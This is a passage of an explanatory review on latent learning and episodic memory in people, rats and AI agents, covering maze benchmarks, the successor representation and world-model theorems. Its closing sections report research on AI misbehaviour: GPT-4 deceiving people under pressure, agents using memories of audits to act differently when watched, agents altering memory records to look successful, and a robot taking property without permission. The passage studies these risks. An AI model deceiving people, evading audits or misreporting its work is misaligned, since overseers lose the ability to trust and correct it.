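| Advantage of remembered over true points | −4.7 ± 10.2 | 12.3 ± 14.5 | 13.3 ± 8.0 | 44.5 ± 14.1 |
| Pictures recalled | 51.8% | 61.8% | 51.1% | 61.2% |

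Both signs were clearer when people didn't know in advance what would matter. When they did know, they seem to have relied more on running totals, which also gave better results. But they remembered as many pictures either way, so they apparently stored the episodes even when they didn't expect to need them.

A fourth experiment tested whether 125 people could use details they had been free to ignore. Each of the first eight rounds had one offer. People who knew in advance which feature the offer would be for were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those who found out afterwards. The ninth round included offers for every feature, without warning. People who had prepared for one feature were right on 57.3% of the offers for the other features.

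Nicholas and Mattar point out that this matches the usual score without advance notice, and conclude that people fell back on episodic memory. But people who had received no advance notice in the ninth round scored 66.7%, about nine points higher. People can apparently use latent details, but this difference suggests that preparing for one feature made the others less accessible.

The last experiment was closer to everyday life. It used 21 photographs, 30 offers such as "things that fly", and a memory test that the 63 participants didn't expect. They were right 70.6% of the time, so people could do well without memorising the pictures for a test. Among the more accurate half, response times depended on how many relevant pictures they remembered. Among the rest, response times depended on the total number of pictures they remembered, as if they were searching through everything. Machines have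 a similar problem when they retrieve too many irrelevant documents.

The main weakness is that the memory tests came after the decisions. Thinking longer about an offer might have made the pictures easier to recall later, which would also link response time to memory. But this wouldn't easily explain why the link weakened when people had advance notice. Nicholas and Mattar also found similar effects when comparing rounds within the same person, so differences in effort between people are unlikely to explain them.

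A 2026 follow-up, *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling* (Nicholas, Chen and Mattar), tracked people's eyes as they considered a choice in front of a blank screen. People looked towards where they had originally seen the relevant items, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network trained on the task reproduced both the choices and the gaze patterns. It had learned to weigh the resources another retrieval would use against how much that retrieval would improve the decision.

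### Latent learning from a predictive map

Rats could also learn a maze latently without recalling any particular run. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often an animal can expect to visit each place in future, given where it is now. Let T be a matrix whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step, given how the animal usually behaves. The successor representation M adds up expected visits over all future steps:

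M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which counts the current state, and γ discounts later visits, as it did later rewards in hindsight relabelling. If R lists the reward in each state, the value of every state is

V = MR

Suppose a maze has only a start, a corridor and a goal box, the rat always runs forward, and each run ends in the box. With γ = 0.9, M is:

| Current state | Start | Corridor | Goal box |
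|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Goal box | 0 | 0 | 1 |

While the maze is empty, R is (0, 0, 0) and all values are zero. Once the rat finds food worth 1 in the box, R becomes (0, 0, 1). M stays the same, but the values change at once to 0.81 for the start, 0.9 for the corridor and 1 for the box. A learner that updates each state only from the next one, once per run, would need three rewarded runs before the start gained any value. The immediate change in values could explain why the late-fed rats improved so suddenly.

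The rat can learn M without any reward, because each step shows which state follows which. After moving from s to s′, it adjusts its prediction for every state j by a fraction α of the error:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α [1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

where 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. This is parametric learning if M is stored in a network's weights. It avoids the latent learning gap for routes in much the same way as masked training does for reversals, because the learner has to predict every state it may reach, whether or not that state is useful at the time.

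M also depends on how the animal explored. If the rat turns back from the corridor half the time, the same food gives the start a value of only 0.68 and the corridor 0.76. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* tests whether this dependence can explain differences between rat experiments. In a 1946 experiment, rats whose unrewarded runs ended at the future food location later learned fastest, followed by rats removed from anywhere in the maze, then rats that hadn't explored. In a 1982 experiment, rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool. Those that had previously found it in a different place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

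The simulated agents used neural networks to approximate the successor representation, M, and learned a maze or an open grid over 50 trials without reward, then 50 with it. Agents whose early trials had ended at the future goal learned fastest, as the rats did. Agents that had explored freely or found the wrong goal still generally did better than those with no exploration. A comparison agent that didn't use a successor representation showed no such differences between kinds of exploration.

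The comparison with rats is qualitative, since the researchers didn't fit the model to the animals' data. They also had agents whose runs ended at the goal replay extra steps of staying there, to imitate rats waiting in the goal box, but didn't do this for agents that explored freely. These extra steps may account for some of the advantage of ending at the goal. The model could explain why Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats improved a little. Runs that end at the goal make the agent expect to be there, and tiny errors in its reward estimates can then draw it toward the goal.

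### Where the two accounts differ

A predictive map explains why the way rats explored matters so much, and perhaps why behaviour during exploration predicted later performance in rats with hippocampal damage. An account based on episodes makes no clear prediction about this until it specifies which runs a rat recalls. But the map M only describes where paths lead, so a rat that ignored food when it wasn't hungry must also have stored the food's location to run there later.

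One can add such information by describing each state with a list of features φ(s) and calculating its reward as φ(s)·w, where the weights w give the current value of each feature. Hunger raises the weight for food, which immediately changes the values of all states. This works only if food is among the features. A map for the photographs in Nicholas and Mattar's last experiment would have needed features for flying, having wheels and 28 other things before anyone asked about them. But someone who remembers a photograph can work out afterwards whether the thing in it flies.

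A map also becomes outdated when the paths change, because M combines all the steps of a route into one number. In the maze Carvalho and colleagues used to test Multitask Preplay, a network that predicted which landmarks it would pass rarely succeeded after a shortcut opened. Memories of the individual steps would still be correct, but the animal would have to work out the new route from them.

The two accounts are compatible, and even the simulated agents with predictive maps used both kinds of storage. They kept every step they took in a memory and replayed random steps to train their networks, the role that complementary learning systems theory originally gave the hippocampus. But they didn't consult this memory when choosing where to go, whereas people seem to have consulted theirs when choosing with the pictures.

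Giving the picture task to amnesic patients could help separate these roles. If flexible decisions require memory of individual episodes, patients should score close to chance when they learn the relevant feature only afterwards, and much better when they know it in advance and can keep a running total. Healthy participants already scored low without advance notice, so the task would have to be easier for this difference to show.

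## Reaching untrained goals in a maze, and what it shows about goal-directed behaviour

Lampinen and colleagues modelled their fourth benchmark on the rat experiments. An agent passes an object in a maze many times on its way to other things, and is then told to go to it. The right answer is a long series of moves rather than a name or a symbol, so this benchmark is the closest of the four to what people ordinarily call pursuing a goal.

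### The mazes

Each maze is a square grid of rooms. A room has 3 × 3 floor squares with walls around them, and random gaps in the walls serve as doors. The agent can step in any of eight directions but sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares centred on its position. From the middle of a room, it sees only that room and its walls. Walls don't block the view, so an agent standing next to a wall sees the nearest row of squares behind it.

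Each maze contains 20 objects, and a cue indicates which one the agent should go to. During training, 15 of them serve as goals and the other five never do, although the agent often passes them. These five differ from maze to maze. If a red sphere is never a goal in one maze, the agent can still learn from other mazes what it looks like and what its cue means. It lacks only practice in going to the sphere in that maze. The held-out codebook pairs worked the same way.

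As a control, the agent has to reach the 15 trained objects from places where it never started in training. If it succeeds, it has learned more than a few fixed routes.

Lampinen and colleagues made two versions, which differ in more than the training method.

| | Reinforcement learning | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes in training | 3,072, some far more frequent than others | 100, all equally frequent |
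| Size | 7 × 7 rooms | 5 × 5 rooms |
| Input | Images | Text characters |
| Goals per episode | 5 | 1 |
| Form of the retrieved episodes | Saved memory states | Full text |
| Irrelevant episodes among them | Yes | No |

In the reinforcement learning version, the kth most common maze appears with probability proportional to 1/k, so the most common maze accounts for about 12% of episodes, the ten most common for about a third, and the rarest for roughly one in 26,000. The agent is therefore often in a maze it barely knows. It gets five goals in a row in the same maze, so it can earn more reward by using what it saw on the way to earlier goals.

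The agent was also trained to reproduce the images and text it received, with a penalty for errors. Without this *reconstruction loss*, it might have failed on the latent objects simply because registering them earned no reward. The loss serves the same purpose as the penalty on codebook definitions.

With oracle retrieval, this agent also received earlier episodes. For technical reasons, it received them as the memory states that the network had computed when the agent first went through those episodes, rather than as images. The network's weights had changed since then, so it had to use states computed with older weights. Lampinen and colleagues expect that this made retrieval somewhat less useful.

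In the cloning version, the network learned from an expert that always took the best path. Each sequence began with the target and the maze number, then alternated between what the expert saw and what it did. In the tests, the network chose the moves itself. The researchers retrieved only paths that came from the same maze and included the target, either as the expert's goal or as something the expert saw on the way. A latent object could appear only in the second way. They also required each path to start at or near the agent's starting place.

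### Results

In both versions, agents with retrieval reached latent objects significantly more often than agents without it. But the agents with retrieval did far worse on latent objects than on trained ones, whereas retrieval had nearly closed the gap for codebooks and simple reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it is harder to turn a memory into a long sequence of actions than to recall a single fact. For example, an agent that gets each move right 95% of the time completes 20 moves without an error only 36% of the time. It can recover from many errors, but each one may take it off the path it remembers.

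The agents without retrieval scored well above zero because an agent can find a latent object by exploring. It can wander from room to room until it sees the object, then walk up to it, as it has learned to do in other mazes. With 20 objects in 25 or 49 rooms, this doesn't take extraordinary luck, so a single success is weak evidence that the agent knew where the object was. The difference between agents with and without retrieval is better evidence. The length of the agent's path compared with the shortest one would be stronger evidence still, as would its first choice of door. The first hungry trial mattered in Means's rat experiment for a similar reason.

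In the cloning version, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether longer sequences or larger batches could explain the benefit of retrieval. These changes helped noticeably only when the ordinary sequences were very short (256 tokens), while retrieval helped a great deal at every length.

Two further ablations concern the reinforcement learning version:

- When each episode had only one goal, the agent with retrieval still did well on trained objects but failed on latent ones. This resembles the failure on reversals and codebooks when no training document gave practice at using context.
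- When the agent trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, it also failed to generalise well to latent objects, even with retrieval. With so few mazes, the network can probably store most of the useful routes in its weights and has less reason to learn to use its context.

The cloning version also had 100 mazes and one goal per episode, yet retrieval helped there. Lampinen and colleagues leave the reason open, but speculate that the two training losses favour different solutions or that text is easier to use than images. Another possible reason is that the paths retrieved in the cloning version started where the agent did, so the agent needed less skill to use them.

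### MERLIN

An older experiment asked what an agent should store in the first place. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, trained an agent called MERLIN on a task with three phases:

1. The agent collects four apples in a T-shaped maze. The room at the end of each arm contains a random object, which is worth nothing.
2. The agent walks down a long corridor and collects more apples.
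3. Back in the T-shaped maze, the agent sees a glass box with one of the two objects in it. Doors now hide both rooms, and it can open only one. The matching object earns 10 points and the other one costs 3.

MERLIN learned to open the correct door, while the comparison agents did no better than chance. The comparison agents learned what to remember from reward alone. Such an agent can learn to store the object only if training traces the reward for a correct choice back to the moment of storage. Training traced rewards back only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, and the corridor took longer than that to cross.

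MERLIN instead used prediction to learn what to store. It compressed each observation into a short list of numbers, then had to reconstruct the observation and estimate future reward from that list. It could therefore store the objects before they had any value. When the glass box appeared, the part of the network that chose actions read mainly from the memory of approaching the same object in the first phase.

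Performance in MERLIN's navigation tasks depended on the balance between the two kinds of prediction, and it fell sharply at both extremes. Too much weight on future reward made the stored numbers insensitive to other features of the scene, and too little made them insensitive to reward.

Wayne and colleagues call this a latent learning effect, but it differs from the gap that Lampinen and colleagues describe. MERLIN trained repeatedly on the whole task, so although the objects changed each time, the agent could learn that the rooms' contents would matter in the third phase. Its memory was also empty at the start of every episode, so it never had to use an experience from earlier training. The result shows that an agent can remember an apparently useless detail through a distraction, which is closer to learning in context than to the rats' first encounter with food.

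### Exploring first, then finding a goal

A small study in *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) is closer to Tolman and Honzik's design because the agents explored before receiving any reward for reaching a place. They explored a grid for 80 episodes with only a curiosity signal and a small penalty per step. A goal then appeared, and Trappe measured how often the agents reached it before they had received any reward for doing so.

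Most of the agents used a network of linked oscillators, which stores information in the relative timing of their rhythms. Between periods of activity, some agents replayed simulated steps that the network reconstructed from its weights. Trappe calls one kind of offline phase "REM-like" replay and another "NREM-like" consolidation, after stages of sleep. For comparison, Trappe included Dyna-Q, a simple version of the Dyna method. Dyna-Q keeps an exact list of the steps it has taken.

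| Agent | Success when the goal first appeared |
|---|---|
| Oscillator network without replay | 6.5% |
| Oscillator network, replay with scrambled timing | 3.9% |
| Oscillator network, replay and consolidation | 32.3% |
| Oscillator network, replay only | 39.4% |
| Dyna-Q with stored transitions | 65.8% |

The agent without replay had also explored, but it could barely use what it had learned. The scrambled version had similar offline activity and did no better, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. The difference between the third and fourth rows is too small to rely on, since each figure has an uncertainty of more than 11 points.

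Trappe attributes Dyna-Q's lead to its exact storage. Dyna-Q records each state, action, next state and reward, while the oscillator network superimposes all its experience in the same weights and reconstructs it with errors. This fits the argument for keeping individual experiences, but the two kinds of agent also learn differently, so storage may not explain the whole lead. The grids were small and the agents could see their full state, which makes exact records unusually easy to use. Dyna-Q also stores single steps rather than whole episodes, and it uses them to practise before acting instead of consulting them while it acts.

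### Habits, cues and models

Reaching a new goal quickly looks like a sign of goal-directed behaviour, which psychologists define strictly. According to Dolan and Dayan, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and if the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. A *habit*, by contrast, is a response that past reward has strengthened, and it persists whatever the outcome is now worth.

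The standard test is *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpalatable. When the rat gets the lever again, pressing produces nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to unpalatable food. If it now presses less, it must be using its knowledge that the lever led to that food, whereas a rat acting from habit presses as before. In another test, the experimenter makes the food equally available without pressing. Goal-directed rats then press less, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

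With training, an action can change from goal-directed to habitual. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people learned to respond for food and one of the foods was then devalued. People with little training took the change into account, while those with extensive training did not. Animals show the same pattern. Tolman noticed that rats at a junction often hesitate and look back and forth before choosing, and do so less as they learn the maze. He took this as a sign that they were moving from searching a map to a more automatic form of control.

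For the maze agents, it helps to distinguish three things that an agent might have learned:

- a fixed habit, such as a sequence of turns that it makes in this maze whatever the cue;
- *goal-conditioned responses*, which link each combination of place and cue to a next move;
- a reusable model of where moves lead and where objects are, from which it can work out a route to any of them.

The table gives what each would predict if the agent could not succeed by exploring.

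| Test | Fixed habit | Goal-conditioned responses | Reusable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained goal, familiar start | Right | Right | Right |
| Switch to another trained goal | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Latent goal | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Familiar route blocked | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right, if it knows another way |

The agents without retrieval fit the middle column best. They changed their route as soon as the cue changed from one trained object to another, which a fixed habit can't explain. But training had linked each cue to particular moves, so the agents could respond correctly without knowing where those moves lead. Switching between trained goals is therefore weak evidence for the first of Dolan and Dayan's conditions, even though it resembles passing a devaluation test in that behaviour follows the current goal.

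A latent goal is a better test of that condition because training never linked its cue to moves in this maze. An agent can still pass without a full model. For instance, an agent that uses the successor representation can reach a newly valuable place along familiar paths but can go wrong when those paths change.

### How many goals show that an agent has a model

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. "Well enough" means that the agent satisfies a *regret bound*, a limit on how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible.

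The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of attempts, and the agent has to choose whether to aim for it to open at least seven times in ten attempts or fewer than seven. A capable agent will choose the more likely outcome, so its choice contains information about the fraction. Varying the threshold and noting when the choice changes gives an estimate of the fraction. Repeating this for other actions fills in the rest of the model.

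The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but the maze agents could see only 25 squares at a time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents whose choices are partly random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information for a world model, and that goals with only two alternative parts are enough to extract it.

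Neither theorem implies that an agent with a few successes on latent objects has a model of the maze. Each maze has only five extra destinations, and the agents with retrieval often failed to reach them. The theorems also don't establish where the information is stored. If the agent is a network plus a store of past episodes, some of the model could be in the store, and the network alone might not satisfy the theorems' conditions.

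### Copying a path or planning one

One objection to the cloning result is that the agent may only have copied the paths it retrieved. Every retrieved path began at or near the agent's position, and the latent object appeared somewhere along it. The agent could have repeated the recorded moves until the object came into view and then stepped towards it. To do this, it would have needed to recognise the object and leave the path at the right moment, but not to know the layout of the rest of the maze.

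Lampinen and colleagues report that they had to select paths by starting place. This suggests that the agent made poor use of paths that began elsewhere, even though those could show the object's location just as well. Training may also have encouraged copying. For a trained goal, the retrieved paths could include one that the expert had taken to the same object from nearly the same place, in which case copying the whole path was correct.

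Copying may even explain some of the failures. A latent object can be visible through a wall, in a room that the recorded path never entered. An agent that follows the path to where the object was visible still has to find the door to that room.

Copying part of an old path for a new purpose still counts as latent learning under the formal definition, because the path served a different goal when the expert took it. Such copying uses the same information that hindsight relabelling would have extracted in advance, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reusable model or can plan. This objection is weaker for the reinforcement learning version, where Lampinen and colleagues describe no such selection by starting place and where an episode contained routes to several goals.

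A test that requires joining two episodes could distinguish copying from planning. Suppose the agent starts at S and has to reach a sphere. One recorded path leads from S through a junction J to a pyramid. Another starts somewhere else and passes through J to the sphere. Neither path contains a route from S to the sphere, but the first path up to J and the second path from J onward together form one.

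An agent could pass this simple version without working out the route beforehand. It could follow the only path available at S, happen to arrive at J, recognise it from the other episode and start copying that one. To prevent this, the researchers could supply four paths that leave S through different doors, with only one meeting the path to the sphere. An agent that copies any available path would choose the right door about a quarter of the time, while one that plans ahead should do much better. Only the first door chosen should count, because an agent that chose wrongly could still find the sphere by exploring. The right door should also lead away from the sphere at first, so that simply heading towards the sphere doesn't help.

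The test would need three controls, all with the same maze and goal:

- a complete path from S to the sphere, to check that the agent can use a retrieved path at all;
- the four paths from S without the episode that reaches the sphere;
- the episode that reaches the sphere without the four paths.

If the agent reliably chose the right door only when it had both kinds of episode or the complete path, copying would not easily explain its success. Copying would be the better explanation if the agent succeeded with the complete path but did no better than chance with the separate parts.

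Researchers could also change the maze after recording the paths. If they close a door on the familiar route, the agent needs a detour, which it can plan only if other episodes show a way round. Opening a new door creates a shortcut, as in the maze used to test Multitask Preplay. Wayne and colleagues randomly changed the doors in one of MERLIN's navigation tasks, but MERLIN trained on such mazes. For a test of latent learning, the changed route should be new to the agent, although it may have practised joining episodes in other mazes. Without that practice, a failure might only mean that the agent had never learned to combine retrieved paths.

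### Failing at a goal is not the same as having none

None of these studies draws conclusions about what kinds of goals such agents have, but it seems reasonable to infer that failure on a latent goal shows a limit of an agent's competence and isn't evidence that the agent has no goals. The agent that can't find the sphere still reaches 15 other objects from new starting places, and changes direction when its instructions change. Similarly, someone who has driven to work for years may be unable to find a post office on the way, but their drive to work still has a purpose.

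The failure also does not guarantee that an agent is safe. An agent that does badly at new goals may do very well at the goals it has practised, and some of those could be harmful. It may also reach a new goal by exploring if it has enough time.

The same weights can fail on a latent goal without stored episodes and do considerably better with them, which suggests that flexibility depends on the weights, the store and the retriever together. A claim that a model can or can't reach new goals is therefore incomplete without a description of what was in the store and who or what selected the episodes. Testing an agent with an empty store may underestimate what it will be able to do after months of use, while having researchers supply the right episode may overestimate it, because ordinary search often misses episodes that don't resemble the question.

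A useful evaluation would therefore test the same weights without memory, with the agent's own retriever, and with oracle retrieval. The difference between the last two would show how much a better retriever could improve performance without further training. Evaluators would also need to repeat these tests as the memory store grows, even though the weights stay the same.

### Competence at the wrong goal

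Memory could also matter for *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Suppose developers train an agent to fetch a red sphere, and in every training maze the sphere is in the north-east room. The agent may learn to go to the north-east room rather than to the sphere. Nobody would notice until the sphere was in a different room and the agent still took an efficient route to the north-east one.

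Goal misgeneralization is nearly the opposite of the latent learning gap, because the agent is competent but training has left it with the wrong goal. In the maze benchmark, the cue specifies the goal and the agent often lacks the competence to reach it, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about goal misgeneralization.

Still, the two problems could interact. Retrieved episodes make an agent better at reaching places it never practised going to, including places nobody wants it to go. The agent that has learned to look for the north-east room would have to search for it in an unfamiliar building, but if it could recall an earlier errand there, it might go straight to the room. Being bad at reaching new goals offers some protection when the goal is wrong, and a good memory would reduce that protection.

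Memory might also help an agent pursue the right goal. If the agent could recall a user correcting it and explaining that the sphere was what mattered, that memory could resolve the ambiguity. Which effect is larger would depend on what the agent retrieves and how it uses it, and the maze experiments measure neither. An experiment could test this by training agents in mazes where the intended goal and a simpler one coincide, then separating the two goals in a new maze. It would compare agents with no memory, memories of routes only, or memories that include corrections. It should record both where each agent goes and how directly it gets there, because a single success rate would mix choice of goal with competence.

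### Risks and benefits of agents that remember

DeChant (2025) considers such memories more broadly in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. DeChant mainly argues for research, presenting little new experimental evidence, and describes four risks.

One is deception. An agent can make a simple denial without memory, but to deceive people in several stages it must keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. DeChant cites a simulated experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally, strategically deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because a scratchpad used during one task is not a store of past episodes, and it comes from a model that is now old.

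Agents may also retain things that users want kept private. A household robot's memories could let one family member spy on another, or give a company or government access to what happened at home.

Memory could improve an agent's *situational awareness*, meaning its ability to connect general knowledge with its own circumstances. This would often be useful, but an agent with bad aims might use memories of past safety audits to work out when audits take place or what they contain, and behave differently during them.

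The remaining risk, unpredictability, is the most closely related to latent learning. DeChant gives the example of a robot that sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. When somebody later asks the robot to bake cookies, it goes into the neighbour's flat and takes sugar, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. The robot has reused an old experience for a new goal, as an agent with latent learning should, but without the permission that made the action acceptable. Researchers have also shown that large numbers of harmful examples in a prompt can override a language model's safety training, and DeChant suggests that a collection of retrieved memories could do the same, even by accident.

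The same records also have benefits. People can't watch everything an agent does, but they can consult its memories to monitor it, check that it isn't being misused, and find out why it acted as it did. Memories may also be easier to control than other information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history may exist only in its memory store, so developers can withhold it.

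DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The memories should be in a form that users can separate from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

Keeping episodes in an external store fits the principles about deletion and separation better than training experiences into the weights. Replay and data augmentation make this separation harder, because deleting the original record doesn't remove what the network has learned from it. DeChant notes that methods for removing information from weights are not yet reliable. A developer who combines retrieval with replay to improve performance may therefore lose some of the control that retrieval alone would have offered.

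Even with an external store, it may be hard to delete everything that implies a fact. Suppose a user wants an agent to forget an illness. The store may contain records of a visit to a specialist, a change of diet and a cancelled trip, none of which mentions the illness. Search systems that miss the connection between lilies and a cat could also miss these records. Monitoring has the same problem, since a search for dangerous actions may overlook a series of episodes that each look harmless.

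The rule against editing is meant to prevent an agent from changing its record to look more successful. If its reward depends on its own report of what it did, altering the memory could be easier than doing the task. But the rule would forbid the merging and rewriting that many current memory systems do. Storing raw records would comply, but DeChant expects them, especially video, to be too large and hard to search, so agents will probably have to store compressed versions. If the agent writes these itself, it can leave things out, even if it can't edit them later. A separate program that keeps the original record, at least for a limited time, would let people check for such omissions.
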